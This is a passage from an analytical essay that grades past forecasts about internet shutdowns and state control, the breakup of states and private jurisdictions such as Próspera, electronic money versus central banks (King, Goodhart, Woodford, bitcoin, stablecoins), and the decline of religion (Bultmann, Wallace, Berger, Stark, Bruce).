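These scores measure repression, which is not quite the same as control, because a government can arrest bloggers and still fail to stop people reading them. Shutdowns are more direct evidence of what governments can do. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, a record. The previous record was 304 in 55 countries in 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). In 2016 campaigners recorded shutdowns in only 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Some of the growth since then may come from better monitoring.

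Iran went furthest in restricting the internet. Its government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026, during mass protests, and began another in February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. The second kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. By May, telecommunications companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which connected subscribers to the global internet if they paid five times the usual price and agreed to surveillance. The authorities also jammed Starlink's satellite signals.

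Russia has tried to avoid choosing between an open internet and none at all. Vesteinsson describes a register of approved services, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, that operators are supposed to keep running during shutdowns. But during mobile shutdowns in May 2026, users reported that some approved sites were also unavailable.

A shutdown may also be a sign of weakness. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that desperate governments would censor information and sabotage useful technologies, and that such measures would work only temporarily. Bangladesh fits their description. Its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, repeatedly cut off the internet during protests, including in 2024, but an uprising removed her from office that August. However, Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected collapsing tax revenue to make governments desperate, and revenue did not collapse. China, the first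 country on Barlow's list, still filters the internet thirty years after he wrote that the guard posts would work only for a short time. It has also required people to register for online services under their real names since at least 2012.

Democracies have also begun to control access. In December 2025 Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks, and platforms had removed about 5 million accounts by March 2026. But in one early survey that Vesteinsson cites, 85% of children under 16 said they still used social media. The government could easily impose the rule on the companies, but they had trouble distinguishing 15-year-olds from 17-year-olds.

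May was right that encryption would spread. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, and billions of people now use encrypted messaging apps. He also warned that anonymous networks would be used for extortion and for trading stolen material, and today's ransomware gangs do roughly what he described. His prediction that governments would find it harder to keep secrets also has some support. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, and in 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of National Security Agency documents.

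But Snowden's documents also revealed that the agency was collecting enormous numbers of communications, often by compelling American telephone and internet companies to hand them over. One respondent to the 2004 survey, Thomas Claburn of *InformationWeek*, had made a more accurate prediction than Gunn. He expected the internet to bring "wide-scale, self-initiated surveillance" because it retained what users posted so well. States still control information, although they are worse at protecting their own secrets and can no longer access some of their citizens' messages.

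### Breaking up into smaller jurisdictions

The United Nations had 185 member states in 1997 and has 193 now. Only three of the eight new members, Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan, became independent in that period. The others, such as Switzerland and Tonga, were existing countries that joined. States broke up much faster just before the web spread, when the end of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia helped raise membership from 159 in 1990 to 185 in 1994. Davidson and Rees-Mogg may have mistaken the end of that wave of breakups for the start of a longer one, since they cited the disappearance of fourteen empires in the twentieth century as part of the process that would dissolve the nation-state.

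Counting countries is a crude test, because the two authors expected "fragmented, overlapping sovereignties", not just more countries. Special economic zones, where businesses get lower taxes or lighter rules, are a better match. The UN's trade agency counted nearly 5,400 of them in 2019, up from about 4,000 five years earlier. But governments set up these zones to attract investment and can change their rules. Almost half are in China, where the central government shows little sign of weakening.

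Davidson and Rees-Mogg had pointed to Hong Kong as a model of the kind of jurisdiction that would flourish. In a preface to the 2020 edition of their book, the investor Peter Thiel conceded that they had missed the rise of China, which had "crushed the city-state of Hong Kong". He called this "less a refutation" than a raising of the stakes, which seems too generous, because they had argued that large states would be unable to hold on to places like Hong Kong. Thiel also thought the "arguable obsolescence of interstate warfare" was a trend still at work, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years later.

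Their prediction that new bodies would appear "exercising some but not all of the characteristics" of governments has been more accurate, since large technology platforms fit that description fairly well. Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of a sitting American president in January 2021. Apple charges commissions of up to 30% on many app sales, which developers often call a tax. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. But platforms remain subject to courts and regulators, as X's case in Brazil shows.

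People who tried to set up private jurisdictions have had more trouble with states than Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes an anti-aircraft platform off the English coast that Roy Bates, a former pirate radio operator, had declared to be the Principality of Sealand. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began offering to host data there, beyond the reach of other countries' laws. It attracted few customers, most of them gambling sites, and was in serious trouble within three years. The Bates family then took over the business. HavenCo's founders had no independent court to hear their complaint, because they had left the reach of British law and depended on a self-declared prince.

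The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed a more gradual route to statehood in *The Network State* (2022). A community would form online around a shared purpose, build trust and an internal economy, buy land in different countries, and finally seek diplomatic recognition. No existing state has recognised one. Srinivasan opened a campus called the Network School in Malaysia in 2024, but its students live under Malaysian law. Other writers have given up the goal of statehood. The EUI Global Governance Programme's *Functional local & network sovereignties* discusses "network sovereignties", communities that share values and goals and "do not compete for territories". These are much more likely to become common, but they would leave existing states in place.

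Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most developed private jurisdiction of this kind. A company registered in Delaware runs it under a 2013 Honduran law that let investors create zones with their own regulations, low taxes and private arbitration. The Honduran congress repealed the law unanimously in 2022. The company then brought an arbitration claim against Honduras for about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual GDP, arguing that the state had promised the zone decades of legal stability. In September 2024 the Honduran supreme court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

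Próspera continued to operate after the ruling, in legal uncertainty. In February 2025 the arbitration tribunal rejected the argument that it should dismiss Próspera's claim because the company had not gone to the Honduran courts first. The National Party, which had created the zones, won back the Honduran presidency in the November 2025 election, which improved the company's chances of a settlement. For protection from the Honduran state, Próspera has relied mainly on a trade agreement that the United States signed with Honduras and its neighbours.

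## Did electronic money replace central banks?

Electronic money has not replaced central banks. Most payments in rich countries are now electronic, as forecasters in the 1990s expected, but central banks still set interest rates and have a larger role than they did then. Bitcoin, which some supporters expected to become the world's currency, is mostly held as an investment. Nearly all stablecoins, a newer kind of private electronic money, are designed to be worth one US dollar each.

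### Base money and final settlement

A central bank supplies base money, which consists of cash and reserves, the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Suppose Anna, who banks with Barclays, pays £1,000 to Ben, who banks with Lloyds. Barclays takes £1,000 off Anna's balance and Lloyds adds £1,000 to Ben's, which leaves Barclays owing Lloyds £1,000. The Bank of England then moves £1,000 from Barclays' reserve account to Lloyds', which pays off the debt. Economists call this final settlement.

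Banks need reserves to settle payments with each other, and only the central bank can create them. It can therefore control the interest rate at which banks lend reserves to one another overnight, and other interest rates tend to follow. The sums involved used to be tiny. In *The Future of Monetary Policy*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (1999) pointed out that American banks held less than $50 billion of reserves in an economy that produced more than $8.5 trillion a year. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could still move a $13.6 trillion market in bonds and other debt by trading a few billion dollars' worth.

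### What Mervyn King said in 1999

In August 1999 Mervyn King, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, how they might lose this power. In *Challenges for Monetary Policy* (King 1999), he described computers that could check in real time whether a buyer could pay, so the buyer would not need a bank balance. The system would follow instructions agreed in advance to sell some of the buyer's financial assets and put the proceeds into whatever assets the seller preferred. Any asset with a real-time market price could be used. Anna could pay Ben by giving up £1,000 of shares, and Ben could receive £1,000 of government bonds, without involving the Bank of England.

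Base money would then have no special role, and central banks' monopoly over it would be worthless. "Central banks would lose their ability to implement monetary policy," King said. Money would no longer exist, but people would still need a unit in which to state prices. A government could define one, perhaps in terms of commodities, and regulate it as it does weights and measures. A regulator would check that the computers were sound.

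King presented all this as a possibility. He said it would take much more computing power than anyone then had, and the only time frame he mentioned was the next hundred years. He concluded that there may well be fewer central banks in the future and that "their extinction cannot be ruled out".

The press did not always keep King's qualifications. The Independent's *Outlook* column the next day kept his "perhaps" and concluded that there would always be a job for central bankers. But in November Denny (1999), in *Electric currency could trash cash*, predicted without qualification that the internet would put central bankers such as Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, out of work, and wrote that King had "already seen the future". King had said that the successors to Bill Gates would have put Greenspan's successors out of business, but only if a chain of conditions held.

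Denny also quoted Charles Cohen, the founder of Beenz, a company that paid people in online credits for visiting websites, as saying it would be "less than a decade" before private companies issued their own currencies. Cohen expected private electronic money to become more popular than official money. Beenz closed in 2001, and official money was still far more popular in 2009. Most of the century covered by the possibility King raised is still ahead, so its grade of "persisted" is provisional.

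### Would people stop using cash?

Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics disagreed with King and Friedman. In *Can Central Banking Survive the IT Revolution?* (2000), he argued that cash would not disappear, and that a central bank could set interest rates even if it did.

Goodhart expected cash to survive mainly because it is anonymous. Someone who takes a banknote needs to know only that it is genuine. An electronic payment passes between two devices, and even if the payer's device keeps no record, the payer can't be sure that the other doesn't. Criminals and tax evaders don't trust each other, so he expected them to keep preferring notes. He thought that much of the demand for cash came from such "bad" behaviour, or from people abroad whose own governments had behaved badly and ruined the local currency. He saw no sign that either was declining.

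He also pointed out that cash was legal tender, whereas taxis and restaurants often refused cards. People already carried it, and handling it cost society little compared with processing cheques, so he expected electronic payments to replace cheques much sooner than notes. The only exception he allowed was an authoritarian government that forced every payment through a device it could monitor.

In letters that Goodhart quotes, King disagreed about anonymity. He saw no significant difference between cash and electronic payments, because anonymity depended on what governments demanded of banks. Money-laundering laws already required banks to report large cash withdrawals, while encryption could make electronic payments very private.

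Goodhart was right about how much cash people would hold. The value of American notes and coins in circulation rose from about $600 billion at the end of 1999 to about $2.4 trillion by late 2025, or from roughly 6% of GDP to 8%. Around four-fifths of that value is in $100 bills, which few Americans use for shopping, and foreigners hold a large part of the total. This fits his view of who wants cash, though many law-abiding people also keep notes as savings.

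Goodhart was less right about how much people would use cash for payments. Cash accounted for 31% of American consumers' payments in 2016 and about 14% in 2024. The argument from legal tender was also weak. In Britain and most of the United States, a shop may refuse cash because legal tender rules apply to debts, not to purchases that haven't been made yet. Goodhart partly conceded this in a footnote, where he wrote that general acceptance matters more than the law. Cash is therefore graded as reduced as a way of paying, although it persisted as something people hold.

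Sweden came closest to giving up cash. In 2017 the researchers Niklas Arvidsson and Jonas Hedman calculated that accepting cash would stop being profitable for Swedish shops on 24 March 2023. They reasoned that handling cash costs a shop about the same whether few or many customers use it, so once cash fell below about 7% of payments, handling it would cost more than the profit on cash sales. Newspapers reported this as the day Sweden would go cashless.

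Most Swedish food shops and pharmacies still accepted cash on that day, and they do now. According to surveys by Sweden's central bank, cash accounts for roughly one in ten shop purchases, so the forecast was fairly accurate about customers, but less so about shopkeepers, who may keep accepting cash for a few regulars even at a small loss. The value of Swedish cash in circulation has fallen by almost half since 2007, which clearly counts as "reduced". But it stopped falling around 2018, and the authorities now advise households to keep some notes at home in case a war or a cyberattack stops card payments.

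### Setting interest rates without scarce reserves

Goodhart's other reply assumes King's world, in which there is no cash, payments pass through a private computer system, and people borrow and lend electronic pounds. To raise interest rates, the central bank offers to borrow those pounds at a higher rate than anyone else is paying. To lower rates, it offers to lend them at a lower rate than anyone else. Either policy may lose money. A commercial bank would soon have to stop, but a central bank is the government's bank and can bear the loss, so profit-seeking banks have to follow its rates.

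The economist Kevin Dowd objected that real governments, always short of money, would not tolerate the losses. Goodhart called this debatable and answered that a government could instead write the rules of the financial system in its central bank's favour. King agreed that central banks could survive that way but argued that they would no longer be necessary, so he and Goodhart disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

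Michael Woodford (2000), in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money*, thought that the central bank could set the overnight rate by paying interest on reserves, without making large trades. If it pays 5% overnight, no bank will lend to another for less. If it announces 6%, the market rate has to rise too, even though the quantity of reserves has not changed. This works even if reserves are not useful for payments, as long as they are as safe as any other overnight investment and the central bank keeps some in existence.

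A central bank can choose both how much of its debt to issue and what interest rate to pay on it, while a private company that chooses the amount must pay the rate the market demands. Woodford's explanation is that a contract in dollars is a promise to deliver balances at the Federal Reserve, or something the other party accepts as equivalent. The market can value a company's promise to pay a dollar at 95 cents today, but a dollar at the Federal Reserve is worth a dollar by definition.

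New Zealand already had a version of this system. From March 1999, its central bank lent to banks at a quarter of a percentage point above its target rate and paid them interest at a quarter of a point below it. In the first year or so, the central bank raised the target five times, and the market rate matched the target on all but 11 days.

Friedman was more worried. Looking ahead "over the next quarter-century", to about 2024, he saw three ways in which banks' need for reserves could shrink until central bankers could announce their wishes but not enforce them, which he compared to an army with only a signal corps. Prepaid cards from telephone companies or the New York subway could become private money, with shops swapping balances on the subway's books. Borrowers could turn from banks to lenders that hold no reserves. Banks could settle with each other privately. He thought the shift away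 from bank lending was likely to continue, and called the other two changes conceivable.

The subway card never became money. New York stopped selling it at the end of 2025, and passengers now mostly tap a bank card or a phone. A telephone company came close in Kenya, where tens of millions of people pay each other through Safaricom's M-Pesa service, but Safaricom has to keep enough money in banks to back every balance. Friedman was right that lending would continue to move away from banks. American banks opened a private instant-payment network in 2017, but it relies on money they hold in a joint account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

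Interest on reserves has worked much as Woodford described. The Federal Reserve paid none when he wrote and began in October 2008. Bennett McCallum, in *Monetary Policy in Economies with Little or No Money*, had also forecast that paying it would probably become the norm. Woodford expected the United States to drop its legal minimum for reserves "before long", and it did so in March 2020. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from nearly zero to more than 5%, even though reserves were abundant. Banks held over $3 trillion of them, more than sixty times as much as in 1998.

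Those rate rises also tested Goodhart's claim about losses. The Federal Reserve was paying banks more interest than it earned on bonds it had bought when rates were low. It lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024, but carried on. In Britain, the Treasury has been covering similar losses at the Bank of England, although Dowd had doubted that a modern government would do so.

This evidence doesn't quite settle the argument with King, because banks still use reserves to pay each other and nobody has tried to set interest rates in an economy where they don't. It does show that a central bank can control rates without keeping reserves scarce, and scarcity was the part of the mechanism that Friedman thought technology would destroy.

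At the Jackson Hole conference in 2001, Woodford argued that better-informed markets could make monetary policy more effective, because central banks could also steer the economy by signalling what they planned to do next. After 2008, with rates stuck near zero, the Federal Reserve and other central banks did this by promising to keep rates low for years, which was meant to bring down the cost of long-term loans. These promises proved quite useful, though they were backed by the central banks' power to act on them.

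### The crises of 2008 and 2020

King's scenario also left out a central bank's job of lending to sound banks when nobody else will. This was the Federal Reserve's original job. Blinder (2019) notes that Congress did not set up the Fed to run monetary policy, and quotes the Fed's official history: "The paramount goal of the Fed's founders was to eliminate banking panics."

In the autumn of 2008, banks stopped trusting each other and largely stopped lending to each other. The Federal Reserve more than doubled its balance sheet, from about $0.9 trillion in August to $2.2 trillion at the end of the year. Part of the increase came from supplying dollars to foreign central banks, because commercial banks in their countries had run short. The Bank of England, where King was by then governor, was making secret emergency loans to two of Britain's largest banks.

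In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors all tried to raise cash at once, and even US government bonds became hard to sell at a sensible price. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them within about a month. This episode is a particular problem for King's system, in which people would pay for things by selling assets instantly at the market price. A computer can confirm that someone owns £1,000 of bonds, but it can't guarantee that anyone will want them during a panic. An institution that stepped in to buy the bonds would have to act a lot like a central bank.

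Central banks persisted, and by most measures they grew. Before long, some critics complained that central banks had too much power. As the Federal Reserve approached its centenary in 2013, Charles Plosser, then president of the Philadelphia Fed, proposed limits on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in *A Limited Central Bank*.

There are somewhat fewer currencies, as both King and Friedman expected. Friedman thought "more countries but fewer currencies" was one of the few safe predictions for the next 25 years, and he was right. The euro has spread from 11 countries to 21, and a few others, including Ecuador, have adopted the US dollar. But politics and inflation contributed more to these changes than electronic payments did.

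### Hayek's private money and bitcoin

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted, on principle, to end the state's monopoly of money. In *Denationalisation of Money* (1976) he proposed that private banks issue competing currencies under their own names. Each bank would adjust the quantity of its currency to keep its purchasing power steady, because customers would abandon a currency that lost value. This was mainly a proposal rather than a prediction, and Hayek expected governments to resist it. In a passage that Denny quotes, he wrote that people had often preferred private money but that government "has usually soon suppressed it".

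Supporters of bitcoin, which began operating in 2009, often claim Hayek as a forerunner. Bitcoin is independent of the state's monopoly on money, but it lacks the part of his plan that was meant to keep prices stable. No issuer adjusts the supply, which follows a fixed schedule towards a limit of 21 million coins, so changes in demand directly affect its price. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value over the course of 2022.

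In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, who ran both Twitter and the payments company Square, told The Times of London that the world would ultimately have a single currency and that he believed it would be bitcoin. Shen (2018), in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Says Bitcoin Will Be the World's Universal Currency*, gives his timing as "probably over ten years, but it could go faster". The Times report, which appears in Zeus News' *Bitcoin will become the world's single currency, Twitter chief says*, gives it as "within a decade" and adds that he expected people to buy coffee with bitcoin. Dorsey's "over ten years" could mean within ten years, which would make his deadline March 2028, or more than ten years.

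The forecast is failing, since only about 2% of American adults in a Federal Reserve survey said they had used any cryptocurrency for a payment in 2024. It was still very good investment advice, because Bitcoin rose from about $9,000 when he spoke to more than $120,000 in October 2025. Expectations of such gains help explain why so few people pay with cryptocurrency, as anyone who expects a coin to be worth much more next year has a good reason not to spend it. With little more than a year left, the dollar and other national currencies are clearly on course to be classed as "persisted".

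### Bitcoin in El Salvador

El Salvador gave bitcoin about as favourable a trial as any country could. It had used the US dollar for two decades, so it had no currency of its own to defend. Many people had no bank account, and money sent home by emigrants made up almost a quarter of the economy, so cheaper transfers would have been worth a lot. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled the legislature, which passed a law in June 2021 making bitcoin legal tender alongside the dollar from September.

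According to BBC News Mundo's *¿Qué pasó con el experimento de Bukele de convertir a El Salvador* (2026), El Salvador's government set up a $150 million trust fund for the launch, put another $50 million into cash machines and other logistics, and gave $30 to each citizen who downloaded its payment app, Chivo Wallet. Bukele promised prosperity, economic freedom and access to finance for people without bank accounts.

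Most people who downloaded the app spent the $30 and did not use it again, according to American research that BBC News Mundo cites. Nine months after the launch, 71% of respondents in a university poll said the law had done nothing for their family's finances. Muth (2026), in *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years*, retells a story from El Zonte, a village that promoters had named Bitcoin Beach. A visiting bitcoin developer paid for a restaurant meal in bitcoin, and the waiter told him it was the first such payment that month.

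El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, retreated reluctantly on bitcoin, according to Ayala's *Bitcóin en El Salvador* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted bitcoin's role cut back as part of a $1.4 billion loan, and in January 2025 the legislature changed the law. The dollar is again the only legal tender, and shops may refuse bitcoin. In October 2026 the IMF approved its latest reviews of the programme and released another $138 million, according to Executive Digest's *FMI liberta 138 milhões de dólares para El Salvador após rever programa* (2026). The government's stock of bitcoin has kept growing, which the IMF now attributes to private donations.

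The IMF's pressure explains why the law changed but not why Salvadorans ignored bitcoin, because they had stopped using the app years earlier. They already had the dollar, which their customers, landlords and relatives abroad used. A writer at the libertarian Cato Institute had identified this obstacle around 2000. The writer considered central banks inefficient and wanted to end the Federal Reserve's role in monetary policy, but did not expect technology to do so, because sellers want to be paid in whatever their own trading partners accept.

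### Stablecoins

A stablecoin avoids that obstacle because its issuer promises that it will be worth a dollar. A company such as Tether or Circle takes a customer's dollar, issues an electronic token, and invests the dollar in something safe, usually short-term US government debt. Holders can send the token to anyone with an internet connection, at any hour, and eligible customers can redeem it for a dollar. The total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025, and about 99% of that was in tokens pegged to the dollar. The total was still only about an eighth of the value of American cash.

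Congress gave stablecoins a legal framework in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which takes effect no later than January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of coins. They must publish a monthly report of these holdings, and they may not pay interest to coin holders.

King was right that private systems could settle payments by themselves. A stablecoin can move from buyer to seller in seconds without any transfer at a central bank. But the price is still in dollars, and the issuer earns roughly the interest rate that the Federal Reserve sets. This is close to the world Woodford imagined, in which people pay with private claims but the central bank still defines the unit of account.

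They have also needed rescuing. In March 2023 Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed, and its coin, which is meant to stay worth a dollar, fell below 90 cents over a weekend. It recovered once the American authorities guaranteed the bank's deposits and the Federal Reserve offered banks emergency loans. In 1999 the economist Tim Congdon had told Denny that he found the extinction of national currencies implausible for much the same reason, since nobody backs a company's money the way a government backs deposits at a central bank.

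Stablecoins probably threaten central banks most in countries with high inflation. In Argentina, Nigeria and Turkey, many people already protect their savings with dollar stablecoins, and buying these on a phone is easier than finding and hiding dollar banknotes. If enough people also start to set prices and wages in dollars, their central banks will lose influence over the economy to the Federal Reserve.

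## Did modern technology make religion disappear?

Modern technology has not made religion disappear. Pew Research Center estimates that about 76% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, down from about 77% in 2010. People who predicted religion's decline were right about much of Europe, where churches have lost most of their regular worshippers, and they look increasingly right about the United States. Technology probably contributed to the decline in these places, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

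Some forecasters thought science and machines would make belief in the supernatural untenable. Others, many of them worried clergy, thought broadcasting would keep believers at home. These claims need separate tests, because someone who watches a service on television instead of going to church may believe as firmly as ever. The internet experts who answered the 2004 Pew and Elon survey expected less change in religion than in any other institution the survey listed.

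### Electric light and miracles

In *The Mythological Element in the Message of the New Testament* (1941), the German theologian Rudolf Bultmann wrote that it is "impossible to use electric light and the wireless" and modern medicine while believing in "the New Testament world of spirits and miracles". Bultmann was trying to save Christianity. He wanted preachers to stop asking people to accept a universe with heaven above and hell below, and instead to explain what the myths meant for human life. People often take the sentence as a forecast that technology would end Christianity, and the Bultmann scholar David Congdon (2016) calls it *The Most Misunderstood Quote in Modern Theology*.

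However, Bultmann did claim as fact that nobody could seriously hold the New Testament view of the world any longer, writing that "there is no one who does". Many people held it in 1941 and many still do. In the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Peter Berger* (2015), the sociologist recalls meeting petroleum engineers in Texas who "could not be much more modern" but were also intensely religious. In Japan, people take new cars to Shinto shrines for a blessing.

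Bultmann granted that some people still believed in spirits and miracles, but he held that their belief had degenerated into superstition and was no longer genuine faith. If every surviving believer counts as superstitious, it is hard to see what could prove him wrong.

### Wallace's forecast of extinction

In *Rituals* (1966), the anthropologist Anthony Wallace wrote that "the evolutionary future of religion is extinction" and that belief in supernatural powers was "doomed to die out, all over the world". He called the process inevitable.

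Wallace's argument begins with rituals meant to control nature, such as rites to bring a good harvest or cure an illness. When a technology starts to do the same job, religious leaders first deny that it works or that it is proper. Once its value is undeniable, they try to take control of it. Finally they leave it to others and concentrate on its moral implications. Wallace thought that over thousands of years this had pushed religion out of practical matters and towards morality, personal troubles and the welfare of society.

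Wallace thought religion had competitors in ritual too, since governments and secular groups could use it just as effectively without gods. Communist states had May Day parades, sacred texts and the tombs of their leaders. American college fraternities isolated, frightened and exhausted their recruits, then admitted them to a new status, much as tribal elders do in puberty rites. Wallace therefore expected ritual to outlive belief in the supernatural, which is closer to religion being displaced than disappearing. He was uneasy about this because people who had revered a god might come to revere the state.

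Wallace expected religion's disappearance to take "several hundred years", a detail that people who quote him often leave out. He also allowed that scattered individuals and small cults would probably always remain. Sixty years is too short to refute his prediction, so the grade of "persisted" is provisional.

If scientific knowledge destroys supernatural belief, scientists should lose that belief first. In 1914 the psychologist James Leuba asked American scientists whether they believed in a God who answers prayer, and about 42% said yes. Edward Larson and Larry Witham repeated the survey in 1996 and got 39%, which counts against the idea. Among the most eminent scientists, though, belief fell from about 28% to 7%, which supports it.

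But it isn't clear that science itself caused the unbelief. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Does Knowledge Destroy Faith?*, a large 1969 survey found that American professors of physics and mathematics were more religious than professors of psychology and anthropology. Irreligious people may also be more likely to choose an academic career.

### Berger changes his mind

In 1968 the sociologist Peter Berger told *The New York Times* that by the twenty-first century believers would probably survive only in small sects, "huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". *Secularization, R.I.P.* (1999), Rodney Stark's attack on the idea of secularization, quotes the forecast. It failed, since most people in 2000 belonged to a religion and the largest religions had more than a billion followers each.

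Berger had withdrawn his prediction by then. In *Secularism in retreat* (1996), he wrote that the world, with some exceptions, was "as furiously religious as it ever was". He pointed to the revival of Islam, which was strong in modern cities and among people with a Western-style education. He also pointed to the spread of evangelical Protestantism, which had 40 to 50 million followers in Latin America, most of them converts.

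He also argued that if the world really were becoming secular, the religious groups that adapted to secular ideas should have done best. Instead, those groups had on the whole shrunk, while groups full of what he called "reactionary supernaturalism" had grown. Pentecostal churches, for example, combined strict morals with ecstatic worship and spiritual healing. This counts against Bultmann's advice to the churches, which was to do nearly the opposite.

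Berger told the Berkley Center that it took him close to twenty years to give up the theory, and that his own liberal Lutheran beliefs had hardly changed. Research on Pentecostals helped to persuade him, as did the American counterculture, which "smelled religious" to him. In *From Secularity to World Religions*, he credits his encounter with the Third World, which made his earlier preoccupation with secularity look ethnocentric. In *Why Science will not destroy Religion*, the historian Peter Harrison similarly criticizes social scientists for treating western Europe's recent history as a model for everyone.

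Berger still allowed two exceptions, western Europe and an international class of people with Western-style higher education. He added that eastern Europe would probably become more secular as it joined the rest of the continent. This forecast has been more accurate than his first. In Poland, the share of Catholics at Sunday mass fell from just under half in the mid-1990s to about 30% in 2024.

### Stark against Bruce

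Secularisation theory holds that religion declines as societies modernise. Stark argued that the theory had been wrong from the start. The English freethinker Thomas Woolston had expected Christianity to be gone by 1900, and Voltaire had expected it to last only another fifty years. Stark complained that later forecasters made the same prediction without giving a date.

Stark argued that Europe had never been very devout, so it had little piety to lose. Many medieval villages had no church, and many priests could not understand the Latin they recited. Churchgoers in early modern England jostled for pews, told jokes and fired guns. He also thought that modern Europeans were more religious than their low church attendance suggested. In Iceland, where very few people went to church weekly, many still prayed and believed in life after death.

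The British sociologist Steve Bruce defended a version of secularisation theory that does not predict religion's extinction. In *The Decline of Religion* (2013), he describes the theory as an explanation of what happened in Western industrial democracies from about the end of the eighteenth century. He rejects the idea that Europeans kept their faith and merely stopped going to church, known as "believing without belonging", as "a fairy story church people tell themselves". In the surveys he relies on, religious identity is more common than belief, and belief more common than attendance, but all three decline together.

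Technology hardly features in Bruce's account of religious decline. Protestants split into rival churches, none of which could impose its views on the rest, so governments gradually had to tolerate them all. When growing industrial towns needed schools, the British state first tried to pay for them through the established churches. Other denominations objected, and the state ended up providing secular schooling that few people had intended. Religion became a private choice, and parents who regard it as a choice are less likely to pass it on. Bruce sees no reason to expect decline where these changes have not happened, so growing churches in Africa do not contradict his account.

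Bruce's and Stark's figures for Britain differ partly because they start in different years. The Gospel Coalition cites Bruce's estimate that Sunday attendance fell from about 50% of the population in 1851 to about 9% in 2001. Stark preferred to count church members from 1800, and on that measure Britain was more religious in the late twentieth century than in 1800. Both can be right, because church membership grew in the early nineteenth century. That growth coincided with steam engines, factories and railways, so it is a problem for any simple theory in which machines drive out religion.

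Events since 1999 have mostly supported Bruce's view. Stark cited a report that the Church of England's decline had halted, but Sunday attendance has since fallen from about a million to about 0.6 million. In Iceland, membership of the national church has dropped from almost 90% of the population in 2000 to under 60%. Stark also dismissed the growth in Americans with no religion as an effect of how surveys worded the question. That group has grown from under a tenth of adults in 1990 to nearly three in ten now.

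Bruce said it would count against his argument if religion became more popular while the forces he blames for its decline were still at work. In 2025 the Bible Society reported that monthly churchgoing among young adults in England and Wales had quadrupled in six years. This would have been a good candidate for such evidence, but surveys with random samples showed no such rise.

Berger greatly respected Bruce and called him "a heroic upholder of the old theory" in The Hedgehog Review's *Interview with Peter Berger* (2006). Bruce argued in an article that Berger had not needed to recant the theory.

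### Where religion has declined

Pew's 2025 estimates show that the share of the world's population with no religion rose only slightly between 2010 and 2020, from about 23% to 24%. This group gained many former Christians, but its members are older on average and have fewer children, which held its share down. The number of Muslims grew by about 350 million, to 2 billion, mostly because Muslims are younger and have more children. The number of Christians grew more slowly than the world population, to 2.3 billion.

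About two-thirds of religiously unaffiliated people live in China, where the ruling party is officially atheist. Affiliation is also a poor measure there, because many people who burn incense or make offerings to ancestors would not say they have a religion.

In *The Three Stages of Religious Decline Around the World* (2025), the sociologist Jörg Stolz and colleagues compared younger and older adults in 111 countries and territories. They found that people typically first attend services less, then consider religion less important in their lives, and finally stop identifying with it. Many African countries are at the beginning of this sequence, much of the Americas and Asia is in the middle, and much of Europe is near the end. This is compatible with Bruce's finding that the measures fall together, because one can start falling before the others and continue to fall alongside them.

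A gap in religiosity between young and old is only indirect evidence of change, since people may become more religious with age. Some formerly communist countries and Israel don't fit the sequence, and few Muslim-majority countries are far enough along in it to show whether they will follow it.

Religious attendance, affiliation and belief have all declined in western Europe. Across Europe, the Christian share of the population fell from about three-quarters to two-thirds in ten years. Attendance and affiliation have also declined in the United States. Gallup found that 30% of Americans attended services weekly or almost weekly in the early 2020s, down from 42% two decades earlier. Belief has mostly persisted there, with 83% of adults telling Pew in 2023–24 that they believed in God or a universal spirit. In sub-Saharan Africa, which now has more Christians than Europe, attendance, affiliation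 and belief have all persisted.

Technology explains these differences poorly. Americans got cars and televisions earlier than Europeans but stayed more religious for decades. East Germany was technologically behind West Germany, yet in a 2008 survey 52% of people in the former East said they did not believe in God, compared with 10% in the former West. The obvious explanation is four decades of communist rule.

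Technology may still have mattered indirectly by making people richer and safer. *Why the Gods Are Not Winning* (Gregory Paul and Phil Zuckerman, 2007) argues that securely prosperous democracies seem immune to mass religious devotion. Prosperity depends on modern technology, but security also depends on things like pensions and public health care, which European governments provide more generously than the US government does.

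### Did religious television empty the churches?

By 1980 American preachers such as Jerry Falwell and Pat Robertson had large television ministries, and leaders of older denominations feared that this "electronic church" was taking their members and money. Both sides then funded a joint study, with $175,000 coming from 39 religious groups. The Annenberg School of Communications at the University of Pennsylvania and the Gallup polling organisation carried it out, and the results came out in April 1984.

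William Fore, an official of the National Council of Churches, which co-sponsored the research, summarises the findings in *Religion and Television* (1984). The audience was much smaller than the preachers had said. Falwell had claimed 25 million viewers for his programme alone, but the researchers estimated from viewers' diaries that 13.3 million people watched at least 15 minutes of religious television of any kind in a week. Fore thought even that was too high, because it assumed 2.4 viewers per set, often at hours when few people watch together.

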